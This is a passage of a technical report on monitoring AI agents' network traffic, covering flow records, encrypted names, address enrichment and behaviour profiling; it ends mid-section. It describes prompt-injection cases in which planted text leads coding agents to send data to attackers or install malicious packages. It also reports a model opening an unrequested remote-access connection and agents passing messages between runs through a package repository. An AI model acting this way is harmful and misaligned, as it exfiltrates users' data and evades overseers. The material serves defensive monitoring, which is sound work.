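# Profiling network destinations to tell satisfactory from suspicious communication by AI agents

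## Background: how AI agents use the network and what a defender can see

Destination profiling means judging a program's network traffic by where it goes. A defender, usually a company's security team, records which outside machines the program contacts, works out what is normal, and investigates deviations. Security teams have long monitored servers and office computers this way. Applying the method to AI agents is newer and more difficult. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next action and is connected to tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a page fetcher.

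An agent works in a loop. Software around the model sends it the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to run. The software runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step, until it writes a final answer. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so each turn of the loop sends traffic over the network, even when the tool only uses a local file. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs alongside logs of what the agents were doing. Their 516 runs of programming and data-analysis tasks produced 20,471 network connections (flows), or about 40 per run.

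### One coding task, connection by connection

Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* gives a good idea of what those connections are for. Between July and September 2025, the firm, which sells network filters, gave seven coding agents the same job: add a leaderboard to a small Python game, store the scores in a database, push the code to a code host, and upload a test report to a public file-sharing site. Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does a similar job and also looks up some documentation.

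To connect to a service, the agent's computer first needs an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. Programs mostly work with domain names such as api.anthropic.com, so the computer asks a server of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, for the matching IP address. It sends this request to port 53, the conventional port for name lookups. A port is a number that marks which service on a machine the traffic is meant for. A plain lookup usually travels over UDP, a transport protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection.

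To call the model, the agent connects to port 443 at the address it received, normally over TCP, the transport protocol that sets up a connection and resends lost data. The two programs then exchange messages using an application protocol, HTTPS, which is ordinary web traffic inside TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web connections. Some model traffic uses QUIC, a newer transport protocol that runs over UDP, instead of TCP. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) reports that almost half of the flows to AI models that the company measured used QUIC. In the Chaser Systems test, most of Claude Code's model requests were 200 to 300 kilobytes because every request repeated the whole history of prompts and tool calls.

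The model's next output calls for adding a database library to the game. The agent runs a package installer, which contacts pypi.org, the public index of Python packages, and downloads files from files.pythonhosted.org. To read the library's manual, the agent makes another name lookup and another HTTPS connection, this time to the site that hosts the manual. Li and colleagues saw this pattern whenever Claude Code fetched a page. But when the same agent searched the web, almost all the traffic went to the model provider, because Claude Code hands the search over to the provider's servers. A defender watching the user's network would see no visit to a search engine.

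Finally, the agent pushes the code to github.com over HTTPS or over SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login that normally uses port 22. This push and the upload of the test report both send the user's own work to a third party. Throughout the task, the agent also generates traffic that nobody explicitly requested. With default settings, Claude Code sent almost a thousand usage reports, totaling 2.4 megabytes, to an Anthropic address during one of the test runs.

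### What a flow record contains

Few defenders store the full content of this traffic. Most keep flow records instead, each of which summarises one connection by listing who contacted whom, when, over which protocol, and how much data passed. *Flow log records*, a page in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, identifies a flow by its 5-tuple: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the protocol. The record below comes from *conn.log*, a page in the manual for the open-source network monitor Zeek.

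| Field | Value | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 5 June 2020, 14:39:59 UTC | When the connection began |
| Source address and port | 192.168.4.76, port 46378 | The machine that opened the connection |
| Destination address and port | 31.3.245.133, port 80 | The machine that answered; port 80 means unencrypted web traffic |
| Transport protocol | TCP | A connection with confirmed delivery |
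| Application protocol | HTTP | A web request |
| Duration | 0.254 seconds | How long the exchange lasted |
| Data sent and received | 77 bytes and 295 bytes | A short request and a short reply |
| Packets sent and received | 6 and 4 | Including packets that only open, confirm or close |
| State | SF | The connection opened and closed normally |

No field gives the name of the website. Zeek's manual shows that the name, testmyids.com, can be read from the packets themselves, but only because this request was unencrypted. About an eighth of a second earlier, the same machine had sent a DNS lookup to port 53 of a local server. A defender who also logs the answers to such lookups can use them to match a name to the address the machine contacts next.

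Some systems also record whether the network's rules allowed the connection. AWS's *Flow log record examples* includes an allowed SSH connection to port 22 and a rejected remote-desktop connection to port 3389.

### What encryption hides, and what it leaves in view

TLS prevents a network observer from reading the prompt, the source code, the fetched page or any password sent with them. The observer can still see the two IP addresses, the ports, the transport protocol, the start and end times, and the volume of data sent in each direction.

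A defender cannot always see the domain name an agent contacts. *RFC 9849*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, explains that TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts most of the opening exchange between two machines but still sends the name of the requested server in readable form. Plain DNS lookups also expose the name. In March 2026 the RFC Editor announced Encrypted Client Hello, a standard that encrypts the name in the TLS exchange (*RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, 2026), and several forms of encrypted DNS already protect it in lookups. Where a client and a server use both, an observer still learns which provider's address the client contacted, but not which site if the provider hosts many behind that address.

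How much this limits a defender depends on where they monitor traffic. A company that only watches its outgoing connection can no longer see destination names. One that runs its own DNS server, or sends all outbound requests through a filtering proxy (an intermediary that permits or refuses each one), can still see them. A proxy can also read content if the agent's computer trusts the proxy's certificate, which is how Chaser Systems decrypted its test traffic. But many organisations would rather not read their staff's prompts. Li and colleagues built their dataset to find out how much auditing is possible without doing so.

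Size and timing carry some information of their own. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that an agent's mix of model calls, tool use and different kinds of output leaves recognisable patterns in encrypted traffic. The paper treats this as a privacy problem, but a defender can use the same patterns as evidence.

### How agents differ from ordinary software and from people

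An ordinary program contacts the destinations its developers wrote into it. A payroll application connects to its database, its update server and perhaps a bank, and it will do the same next month. That regularity lets a defender write a behaviour profile, a description of the destinations, ports, protocols, volumes and timing expected of one program. The defender can then enforce the destination part of the profile with an allow-list, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others.

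Part of an agent's traffic is just as regular. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* lists seven domain names that Claude Code needs for model calls, sign-in, updates and a few smaller functions. The list doesn't include pypi.org or the site with the database manual, because those names came from the task. Anthropic's *Network requirements* makes the same distinction for Claude Science. The application itself uses a small fixed set of domains, and a larger, adjustable set applies when Claude runs analysis code. The amount of traffic also depends on the task. In the data of Li and colleagues, a run in which the agent operated websites and office applications produced about 219 flows on average, more than five times the average for coding.

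In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) see AI agents as breaking the assumption behind most existing defences that a system behaves predictably enough to treat any deviation as a possible violation. An agent deviates as part of doing its job. A destination it has never contacted before may be an attack or the manual for a library that is new to it.

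When Cisco had a research agent gather public information about the company, the agent drew on 44 web sources and generated 26.8 megabytes of traffic, 450% more than a person doing the task by hand. Most of the increase was traffic to and from the model. Agents also send more data out. About 9% of the flows to AI models that Cisco measured carried more data out than in, compared with roughly 0.5% of other web flows. A large outbound volume is one of the usual warning signs of exfiltration, the sending of data to a party who should not have it, but agents also produce it in normal use.

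Speed is a less reliable sign of an agent, and a rule that flags traffic "faster than a human" would miss many agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared 72 website visits by people with 216 by agents on the same three tasks. The median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.6 seconds for people, although the visits lasted about equally long (44 seconds for agents and 39 for people). Waiting for the model to choose each step probably accounts for much of the agents' delay. Agents may still get through more pages than a person over a whole task, and Cisco describes them as working at software speed. Their pace also varies from one agent to another. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents and found Claude's requests fast and steady, Gemini's slow but evenly spaced, and ChatGPT's the most irregular.

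### Four causes of an unwanted connection

An agent can end up at a destination its owner would not want for four reasons.

- Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction; OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report with hidden instructions that lead a coding agent to send repository data to an attacker's server.
- A compromised tool or package contains code that opens connections of its own, whatever the model intended when it installed or called it.
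- A misuse request comes from the user, who asks the agent for something harmful, such as attack code, and gets it.
- An unrequested action comes from the model itself, as when a model that Alibaba was training opened a remote-access connection to an outside address with no instruction to do so, an episode that *Let It Flow* (2025) describes.

The causes can also combine, as when prompt injection leads an agent to a compromised package. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, recounts such a case, which Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026. A file in a customer's Downloads folder contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not determine how the file had got there. The package came from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, so the first connection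 in such an attack would ordinarily go to a destination that coding agents visit all the time.

It is often easier to tell from network evidence that something happened than to tell why. In the Alibaba case, the first warning came from the company's cloud firewall, which flagged outbound traffic from the training servers. The engineers had to match the firewall's timestamps against their training logs to find that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code.

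### Satisfactory, unresolved and suspicious

Communication is satisfactory when it fits the behaviour profile and serves the task the agent was given. It is suspicious when it departs from the profile, or matches a known sign of harm, strongly enough that a defender should block or examine it. It is unresolved when the evidence places it in neither class.

Some real traffic belongs in the unresolved class. On every run, Chaser Systems saw the code editor Zed download 52 megabytes from npm's registry, which hosts JavaScript packages, although Zed is written in Rust, which has its own package registry. That is an odd amount of data, even from a reputable destination. The cause may be harmless, such as Zed installing a helper program for itself, but it can't be determined from a flow record.

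The first definition is hard to apply mainly because it depends on the task, and the same connection can be satisfactory for one task and suspicious for another. The agents in the Chaser Systems test uploaded a file to a public file-sharing site because the user had told them to. The same upload during a job that called only for fixing a typo would look like exfiltration, yet the two flow records could match in every field except the time. Papers on agent permissions give similar examples. *Sapien* (2026) uses a payment, which is right when the user has asked for a refund to a particular person. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) uses an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Forwarding them may be proper if the agent's job is to handle urgent mail, but improper if its job is only to summarise the inbox. Tran and colleagues make a similar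 point about recipients, noting that medical details that belong in a health application violate privacy when they reach a restaurant-booking service.

An agent can use even an approved destination for a purpose the defender did not intend. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses a case in which OpenAI agents had access to a package repository for downloading software and used it to pass messages between separate runs. The paper leaves open whether the agents or the set-up of their environment was at fault. A list of permitted destinations would not have caught the messages, because the repository would have been on it.

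## What an address, a port and a protocol reveal about a destination

The flow record in the previous section listed its destination as 31.3.245.133, port 80, over TCP. To judge a connection like that, a defender needs to know who runs the machine, what kind of service it offers and what the agent was probably using it for. The address, port and protocol each help answer these questions, but less than they used to, because many services now share addresses and nearly all web traffic uses the same encrypted protocol.

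### Adding facts to an address

An IP address is only a number, so monitoring tools look it up in other records, a step that security teams call enrichment. They usually try to add five facts:

- The domain name, which comes most reliably from a log of the DNS answers the agent's machine received. A reverse lookup, which asks DNS for the name attached to an address, often returns only the hosting company's label for the machine.
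- The network owner. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks called autonomous systems. Each has a number (ASN), and public routing data links addresses to these numbers.
- The country, which commercial databases estimate from registration records and measurements.
- The age of the domain, and the date when the company's own machines first contacted it. Attackers often use a domain for a short time and then drop it, so one that appeared yesterday deserves a closer look.
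- The reputation, meaning whether other defenders have linked the address or domain to malware, phishing or other abuse.

IPinfo's *AS14618*, a page about one of Amazon's networks, shows how much a defender can learn from knowing who owns a destination's network. The network is in the United States, its type is "hosting", and its number dates from November 2005. It has about 20 million IPv4 addresses and hosts about 12.4 million domains. A defender who finds an agent's destination in this network learns that it is probably a rented server, but not who is renting it. A site on the network may also be much newer than the network itself.

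An address's country can also mislead. Large providers often announce one address from many places so that each user reaches a nearby machine, and a Brazilian company's website may answer a German agent from Frankfurt. For ordinary servers, an unexpected country is still a useful clue. *How to Secure Enterprise Networks by Identifying Malicious IP Addresses* (Sakazi and Gilvarg, 2025) describes two servers at a customer of the security company Akamai that contacted an address in a country unusual for that network, and the address belonged to a ransomware campaign. Akamai already knew about the attack when it tried its method on the data, so this was not a blind test.

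Reputation works only for addresses that someone has seen before. One Akamai customer's network contacted 462 new destination addresses in a single day, and a defender has to score connections to addresses like these from their context instead.

### Many sites behind one address

IPv4 allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and they have become scarce and expensive, so hosting companies put many sites on each one. At one time an address could serve only one site over TLS, because the server had to present a site's certificate before it knew which site the client wanted. An extension called Server Name Indication (SNI) solved this by having the client name the site in its first message. The address now only has to lead to the provider, which uses the name to find the site.

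*On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, reports that in February 2025 only 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org had an IPv4 address to themselves, and 50 addresses served 55% of these domains. Some of the most crowded addresses hold mainly parked domains, which their owners have registered but don't use. But sharing is just as normal for live sites, and a single address belonging to Squarespace, a website builder, served almost 9.8 million of them. Popular domains share less often, but only 19% of the hundred most popular had their own address.

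One of the paper's authors works for Cloudflare, a content delivery network that serves its customers' sites from machines around the world. Address-based blocking has hurt Cloudflare, so the company has an interest in the result. However, the counts of domains per address come from a large public DNS archive and the researchers' own lookups. They are probably too low, because the researchers counted a domain and all its subdomains as one.

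The number of domains sharing an address varies widely between providers and even within one provider. Amazon, Cloudflare and Google Cloud consistently had thousands of domains on an address. Squarespace had a few very crowded addresses, but its median address hosted only three domains. An address with three known tenants therefore helps a defender identify the destination far more than one of Cloudflare's main addresses, which barely narrows the possibilities.

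Blocking or permitting a shared address affects every site on it. In 2022 Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block several websites by address. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, and people in Austria lost access to thousands of unrelated sites. A defender who permits a shared address so that an agent can reach one site also lets it reach all the others.

Habib and colleagues doubt that IPv6, the newer format with vastly more addresses, will solve the problem. They found that providers still place several domains on one IPv6 address, though on a smaller scale, and they expect large providers to keep moving services between addresses as they do now.

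### Why a list of addresses goes stale

A service's address can change when its owner switches hosting company, adds capacity or moves traffic away from a failing data centre. The domain name stays the same, so users don't notice. From 2020 a single Google address served more than 43 million domains, mostly parked ones. In October 2023, after Squarespace had bought Google's domain registration business, those domains moved to an Amazon address, and anyone still using the Google address to identify them would have been wrong about all of them.

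Large providers publish their address ranges so that customers can keep firewall rules up to date. When AWS launched its file in 2014, it told customers to expect changes several times per week. The file omits some services and the ranges that customers bring with them. The network monitoring company Kentik reported in *AWS Announces Super-aggregates, Massively Expands BGP Footprint* (2024) that the IPv4 space AWS announced to other networks grew from 49 million to 157 million addresses on a single day in December 2024. The new total is about one in every 27 possible IPv4 addresses. AWS had probably held most of the added addresses already, so few if any services moved, but a tool that identifies owners from routing announcements would have had to relabel more than 100 million addresses.

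Microsoft gives defenders a little more warning of changes to the addresses used by its cloud, Azure. The file on its *Azure IP Ranges and Service Tags* (2026) page grew from 3.4 megabytes in the May 2024 edition to 4.1 megabytes at the end of August 2026. Microsoft updates the file weekly and waits at least a week before using a new range, so a company that imports each new file promptly should stay ahead of the changes. A company that imported the file only once will eventually refuse connections to legitimate services or mislabel them.

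GitHub, the code host that many coding agents use, also publishes its addresses but recommends against allowing traffic by IP address. GitHub changes these addresses from time to time, and the published list can omit some services, such as the one that stores software packages.

### What the port used to show

Services can run on any port, but most stay on their usual one so that clients can find them. This once made the port a fairly good guide to purpose. An older GitHub help page listed four ports for companies to open: 22 for SSH, 80 for unencrypted web traffic, 443 for HTTPS, and 9418 for Git's own unencrypted protocol. A flow record alone was then enough to distinguish a developer browsing the site from one downloading code over port 9418.

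Most of an agent's traffic now goes to port 443. In the coding task from the previous section, only the name lookups, and the code push if it went over SSH, used another port. Traffic on the wider web is similar. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 95% of all requests on Cloudflare's network used HTTPS, as did 88% of requests that Cloudflare classed as automated, which include search crawlers and simple scripts as well as agents.

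Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, looked for ways to find unapproved agents on company computers. One simple rule they tested was to flag any program that ran in an interpreter such as Python, held an outbound connection on port 443 and had started a shell. The rule flagged all the "behavioural twins" of their test agents, which were identical scripts that talked to an ordinary web service instead of a language model. It would also match npm install, the command developers use to add JavaScript packages, because npm downloads over HTTPS and runs installation scripts through a shell.

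The detector that Canale and Soulis built also identifies the remote service, either from the domain name or from address ranges belonging to one provider. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs. The test was small, with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads on one workstation, so it can't establish an error rate for a real company. But it shows why the port is a poor substitute for identifying the remote service.

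The port is most useful when it isn't 443. For example, two common kinds of database server usually use ports 1433 and 3306. A coding agent has good reason to contact a database on its own machine, but a connection to port 3306 at an unfamiliar outside address would be worth checking.

### What the protocol suggests

Because ports are only conventions, some monitors also examine the packets themselves to work out which application protocol is in use. Zeek, the monitor that produced the flow record in the previous section, does this. The protocols an agent is likely to use suggest different purposes:

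- Direct TCP, with no application protocol that the monitor recognises, tells a defender little except that two programs exchanged data. It may come from a specialised tool. If all of an agent's approved tools use HTTPS, it needs an explanation.
- UDP carries most name lookups, as well as voice and video calls. A large UDP exchange with port 443 is probably QUIC, and therefore web traffic.
- SSH suggests remote login, file copying or a code push. A push to a known code host is routine for a coding agent. An SSH session with an unknown machine is more worrying, since it may give one computer control of the other, and encryption hides the commands.
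- DNS normally goes to the organisation's own resolver, the server that looks up names on behalf of its machines. Attackers have long used lookups to smuggle out data, in part because defenders often monitor DNS loosely, as *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) explains. A flood of long, unusual lookups under one domain is a known warning sign.
- HTTPS fits nearly every purpose. An agent can use it to read a manual, call a model or upload a customer database, so the defender has to rely on the destination's name, the volume and the direction of the data.

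### The name at the start of an encrypted connection

For HTTPS, the most useful clue is normally the server name in the first TLS message. It is far more specific than the address, so a defender can use it to tell a package index from a file-sharing site even when both use the same content delivery network. It doesn't show what the agent did on the site or whose account it used.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides this name, as Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues describe in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*. The client gets the server's public key through DNS, then prepares two versions of its opening message. It uses the key to encrypt the inner version, which contains the real server name. The outer version is readable and contains a general name for the provider, such as cloudflare-ech.com. The provider decrypts the inner version and passes the connection to the right site. An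 observer sees only the general name, which can stand for more than a million domains.

ECH protects the name only if the client encrypts its DNS lookup too. DNS over TLS and DNS over QUIC normally use port 853, so a defender can see that a machine is sending encrypted lookups. DNS over HTTPS uses port 443 and blends in with web traffic. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) points out that DNS over QUIC can also run on port 443, where it looks like web traffic over QUIC.

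Most domains did not support ECH in 2025. Hajda and colleagues found ECH keys for 8.2% of 13.4 million domains in February, and for 15.6% of the responding domains in a list of the million most popular sites in July. Cloudflare ran 99.99% of them. About one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day between April and September 2025, but Firefox made only about 180 million of these connections a day, compared with 60 billion in which it sent random filler in the ECH field. Browsers send this filler so that network equipment can't block ECH without also breaking ordinary traffic. A defender who treated the field as suspicious would flag almost every connection Firefox makes.

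Figures from 2026 disagree on how much DNS traffic is encrypted. APNIC's *Authoritative DNS over encrypted transport at OARC 45* (2026), a May article from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, puts encrypted lookups at 25% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) gives 11.7% for the same resolver in May and 12.9% for July to September. The lower estimate is probably safer, because TechnologyChecker took its monthly numbers from Cloudflare's published statistics, while APNIC doesn't explain where its figure comes from. APNIC suspects that the share is much smaller at ordinary internet providers' resolvers.

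Neither set of figures measures agents. An agent that drives a browser will use ECH when the browser does, but a command-line tool depends on its encryption library. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used libraries, did not support ECH in early 2026. So for most agent connections in 2026, a defender at the edge of the network can probably still read the server name. That could change quickly if more hosting companies follow Cloudflare. Some network operators and security specialists are already worried about the spread of ECH. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) discusses its effects on threat detection and content filtering in schools and companies.

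### Four places to observe from

What a defender can learn also depends on where they monitor traffic. The table compares four common observation points. The network edge is where an organisation's traffic leaves for the internet.

| | Network edge | DNS resolver | Filtering proxy | Agent's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination address and port | Yes | Only the addresses it returned | Yes | Yes |
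| Domain name | Yes, unless ECH and encrypted DNS hide it | Yes, for every lookup it receives | Yes, in each request | Usually, if the defender records it in time |
| Volume and duration | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with continuous recording |
| Program that opened the connection | No | No | Only if each program has its own login | Yes |
| Encrypted content | No | No | Only if the proxy decrypts it | Sometimes, in the agent's own logs |
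| Typical blind spot | Laptops on other networks | Lookups sent elsewhere, and connections that need no lookup | Traffic that doesn't pass through it | Programs inside containers or virtual machines |

Matching names from a resolver's log to an edge monitor's flow records can be ambiguous. A machine may look up two sites that share an address and then connect only once. It may also reuse a stored answer, so no lookup appears near the connection.

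The agent's own machine is the best place to find out which program made a connection, because a developer's laptop may have an agent, a browser and a dozen update services all using port 443. But some of the evidence there is short-lived. Canale and Soulis's detector takes periodic snapshots and gets many domain names from the list of recent lookups that Windows keeps. For a model provider behind a shared content delivery network, the name stayed in that list for only one to five minutes. After that, the detector had an address but couldn't identify whose service it was. It also detected an agent that connected intermittently in about one scan out of three. A sensor that recorded each lookup and connection as it happened would avoid much of this problem, but it would collect far more data about the user.

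### One connection, enriched step by step

Suppose an agent is adding the database library to the game from the previous section. It opens a TCP connection to port 443 at an address in 44.192.0.0/11, a block of about two million addresses that Amazon owns. The agent's machine sends 40 kilobytes and receives 900. From this, the defender can tell almost nothing about the connection's purpose.

1. The monitor recognises TLS in the opening packets. The connection is therefore very likely to be web traffic, and the defender can largely dismiss the possibility of an SSH login on an unusual port.
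2. The address belongs to AS14618, Amazon's hosting network in the United States. This rules out a home computer or an obscure foreign network. But anyone can rent a server from Amazon, so the defender still doesn't know who runs the service.
3. The published ranges list the address under EC2, Amazon's server rental business, and not under S3, its file storage service. An upload to S3 storage is now unlikely. Some uncertainty remains about the tenant, because AWS runs some of its other services on EC2 addresses.
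4. The resolver's log shows that a tenth of a second earlier the machine looked up docs.example.org and received this address. The TLS opening contains the same name. Together these settle which of the sites in Amazon's network the agent contacted.
5. The domain is eleven years old, has no reports of abuse, and gets regular visits from other developers at the company. The defender can be fairly confident that nobody set it up for this attack. An old and respectable site can still have been broken into last night.
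6. A sensor on the agent's machine shows that the page fetcher opened the connection. This removes the suspicion that the newly installed package had started making connections of its own.
7. The site hosts the manual for the database library, which the agent needs for its task. The connection now has a plausible purpose as well as a known destination.

The defender still doesn't know what was in the 40 kilobytes that the agent's machine sent. They could be a few dozen ordinary page requests over one connection, or they could include a file from the project. To find out, the defender would need a proxy that decrypts the traffic or the agent's own log of its tool calls.

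## How behaviour profiles are built

A behaviour profile describes one source of traffic, so a defender first has to know which connections belong to that source. If an agent runs on a developer's laptop and the defender profiles the whole laptop, the developer's own browsing will make almost any destination look normal for the agent.

### Tying a connection to an agent and a task

The easiest way to identify an agent's traffic is to give the agent its own machine, address or proxy login. Howarth's *How to Monitor and Investigate AI Agent Network Traffic* recommends tagging such machines or address ranges in the monitoring system. Howarth works for Plixer, which sells this kind of monitoring, but the advice is sound whichever product a company uses.

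However, many agents share a machine with their user. The operating system records which process (running program) owns each connection, but that process is often not the agent itself. For example, when an agent adds a software library, it starts a shell, the shell starts a package installer, and the installer opens the connection. A sensor on the machine can trace this chain of processes back to the agent.

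*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the process chain with timing and matching text. An action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply probably results from it. Text matches when, for example, a web address in the model's reply also appears in the next command. The tool reads the model's replies on the agent's machine, after the encryption library has decrypted them. It slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

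These signals can link a connection to a task as well as to an agent. In one test, an agent's task was to download and build a program, but hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37 and linked the page visit to the upload. A second language model then analysed the sequence and flagged the upload as inconsistent with the task.

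The links are harder to find when an agent sets up work to run later. It might write a script and schedule it to run overnight, after the agent has exited. The system's scheduler then starts the script, so the agent isn't among the script's parent processes, and there is no recent model reply to match. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each exchange with the model a label. The tool copies the label to any file the agent writes, to any process that later opens or runs the file, and to the connections that process makes. In two case studies it traced delayed actions back to the exchange that caused them, and it slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

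Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels are wrong. Labels can spread too far if many programs read a marked file, and can miss a link. Both tools read the agent's prompts, so they raise the same privacy problem as a proxy that decrypts traffic.

Attribution is weaker when a defender can only watch the network. The size and timing patterns mentioned earlier can help identify the agent, and Canale and Soulis cite a study that did this with a score of 0.866 out of 1. But the result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the process or the user.

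### Agents that nobody registered

A company can't profile an agent it doesn't know about. The November 2026 study by Canale and Soulis deals with agents that employees run without approval, which range from commercial products to home-made Python scripts of a few dozen lines.

The program Agent Detector scans a Windows computer every hour. It looks for six kinds of evidence: a program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and signs of past use. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services and related sites. Claude Code left evidence of all six kinds on the test machine. A home-made script that imitated an agent left only two kinds, a connection to Anthropic's addresses and a shell.

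Besides the test agents and their harmless "behavioural twins" described in the previous section, the study included three AI components that were not themselves agents, such as a script that calls a model but has no tools. The synthetic agents contacted real model services with invalid keys and sent harmless commands to a shell. The researchers ran everything five times and used the majority result.

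| Detection method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a port 443 connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a port 443 connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score in the last row overstates how well detection works. Agent Detector found two of the agents in only three runs out of five, and the researchers had already corrected two faults that the same test had exposed. The scans also ran within seconds of each agent's start, when the evidence was fresh. The zero in the first row slightly understates the name-based method, because the synthetic agents had no product names to match. On the researcher's own workstation, that method found the real AI tools.

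The detector can identify a provider on a shared content delivery network for only a few minutes after the DNS lookup. Anthropic publishes addresses that serve only its own API, so connections to them remain identifiable. For other providers, a company needs continuous records to build a usable profile. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record program starts, connections and DNS lookups as they happen, though Canale and Soulis did not test it.

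The researchers also had an attribution problem in their own tests. They used an AI coding agent to run the tests, and in an early run Agent Detector assigned one of the test programs to that agent. This was correct, since the coding agent had started the program, but it wasn't useful for the experiment. Companies will face the same problem when one agent starts another. They can put all the traffic in the first agent's profile, which makes the profile very broad, or give each agent its own profile, which requires some way to record which agent started which.

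### Profiles that a manufacturer declares

Once the defender knows whose traffic they are looking at, they need a description of what it should be. For simple devices, the manufacturer can write one. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, set out a standard for this, known as MUD or RFC 8520. It works in four steps:

1. A device, such as a light bulb, joins the network and sends a web address that identifies its type.
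2. A program called the MUD manager downloads the device's profile from that address.
3. The manager checks the digital signature on the profile, to make sure that nobody has altered it.
4. The manager turns the profile into rules for the local network equipment, which then refuses any connection the profile doesn't list.

The standard's sample profile lets a device open TCP connections to port 443 at test.example.com and that server reply. It uses a domain name because the server's address may change. A profile can also refer to groups of machines. For example, a printer's profile might allow print jobs from anywhere but allow only the local network to open its management page.

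MUD has limits even for simple devices. A device may misreport its type to gain more access, so Lear and colleagues advise against granting extra access unless the web address of the device's profile arrives securely, for instance in a certificate. They also treat the profiles as suggestions that the network's administrator can change or ignore.

*Clear as MUD* (Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2018) showed how to produce such profiles when manufacturers don't supply them. The researchers recorded the traffic of 28 household devices for six months. Their tool, MUDgee, replays a recording, uses the DNS answers in it to turn addresses into names, and writes a rule for each service the device used. For 22 of the devices, a short fixed list was enough. One blood pressure monitor looked up only one domain name and uploaded its readings there on TCP port 8777. *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network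 Behavior using MUD Profiles* (Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2019) later used known profiles to recognise devices on a network and detect changes in their behaviour.

A thermostat, like the blood pressure monitor, suits this method because it has one job and its maker knows which servers that job requires. The Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, was much harder to describe. It contacted a lighting company's service to control a lamp, and it could contact an Australian news site at a user's request. Users can keep adding functions, so Amazon can't list every destination in advance.

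The problem is much worse for an agent, because it can choose a new site at any step. Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers from MUD because their manufacturers "cannot envision a specific communication pattern". They add that MUD alone is unsuitable for devices with few uses but very broad communication. An agent with a page fetcher fits that description well.

Even for simple devices, MUD has not been widely adopted. Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues (2026), in *From Source Code to Network Profile*, attribute this largely to the work of writing accurate profiles and keeping them up to date. Recording traffic is easier, but it misses connections that a device makes only during an update or after a fault. Their tool, AutoMUD, reads the device's source code and can find such connections without waiting for them to happen.

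Source code would be less useful for profiling an agent. It should reveal the servers used for model calls, updates and usage reports, but for a page fetcher it would probably show only that the tool can open an HTTPS connection to any URL the model outputs. A declared profile can therefore cover the destinations that the agent's own software contacts, such as the seven domains Anthropic lists for Claude Code, but destinations that depend on the task have to be identified from another source.

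### Profiles learned from traffic

The alternative is to learn from what a source has done before. Kuai Xu, Zhi-Li Zhang and Supratik Bhattacharyya presented an influential version of this idea in 2005 and developed it further in a journal article, *Internet Traffic Behavior Profiling for Network Security Monitoring* (2008). They wanted to find scans, worms and other attacks in the traffic of a large internet provider. There was too much traffic for people to read, so they looked for a compact way to describe how each machine communicates.

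The method divides traffic into five-minute periods and picks out the busiest source addresses. For each address, it measures how varied the source ports, destination ports and destination addresses are, and rates each of the three as low, medium or high. This gives 27 possible classes of behaviour. For example, one class contains machines that use few ports but contact many addresses, as scanners often do when they try one machine after another in search of an open service. Xu and colleagues found that common services and some kinds of attack had stable, distinctive patterns, so an operator could concentrate on the unusual ones.

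They measure variety with relative uncertainty, or RU:

RU = H(X) / log min(N, m)

Here X is the feature the defender is studying, such as the destination address, N is the number of values it could take, and m is the number of observations. H(X) is the entropy of the observed values, a standard measure of how spread out they are. It is the sum of −p log p over those values, where p is each value's share of the observations. The denominator is the highest entropy possible with that many values and observations, so RU runs from 0, when every connection goes to one destination, to 1, when the connections are as spread out as possible.

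Suppose a coding agent makes 100 connections: 60 to its model provider, 25 to a code host and 15 to a package index. Using logarithms to base 2, the entropy is

H = (0.60 × 0.737) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.15 × 2.737) = 1.35

There are billions of possible addresses but only 100 connections, so m, the smaller of the two numbers, is 100. The highest possible entropy is log 100 = 6.64, and RU is 1.35 / 6.64, or about 0.20. The table compares this with two other sources.

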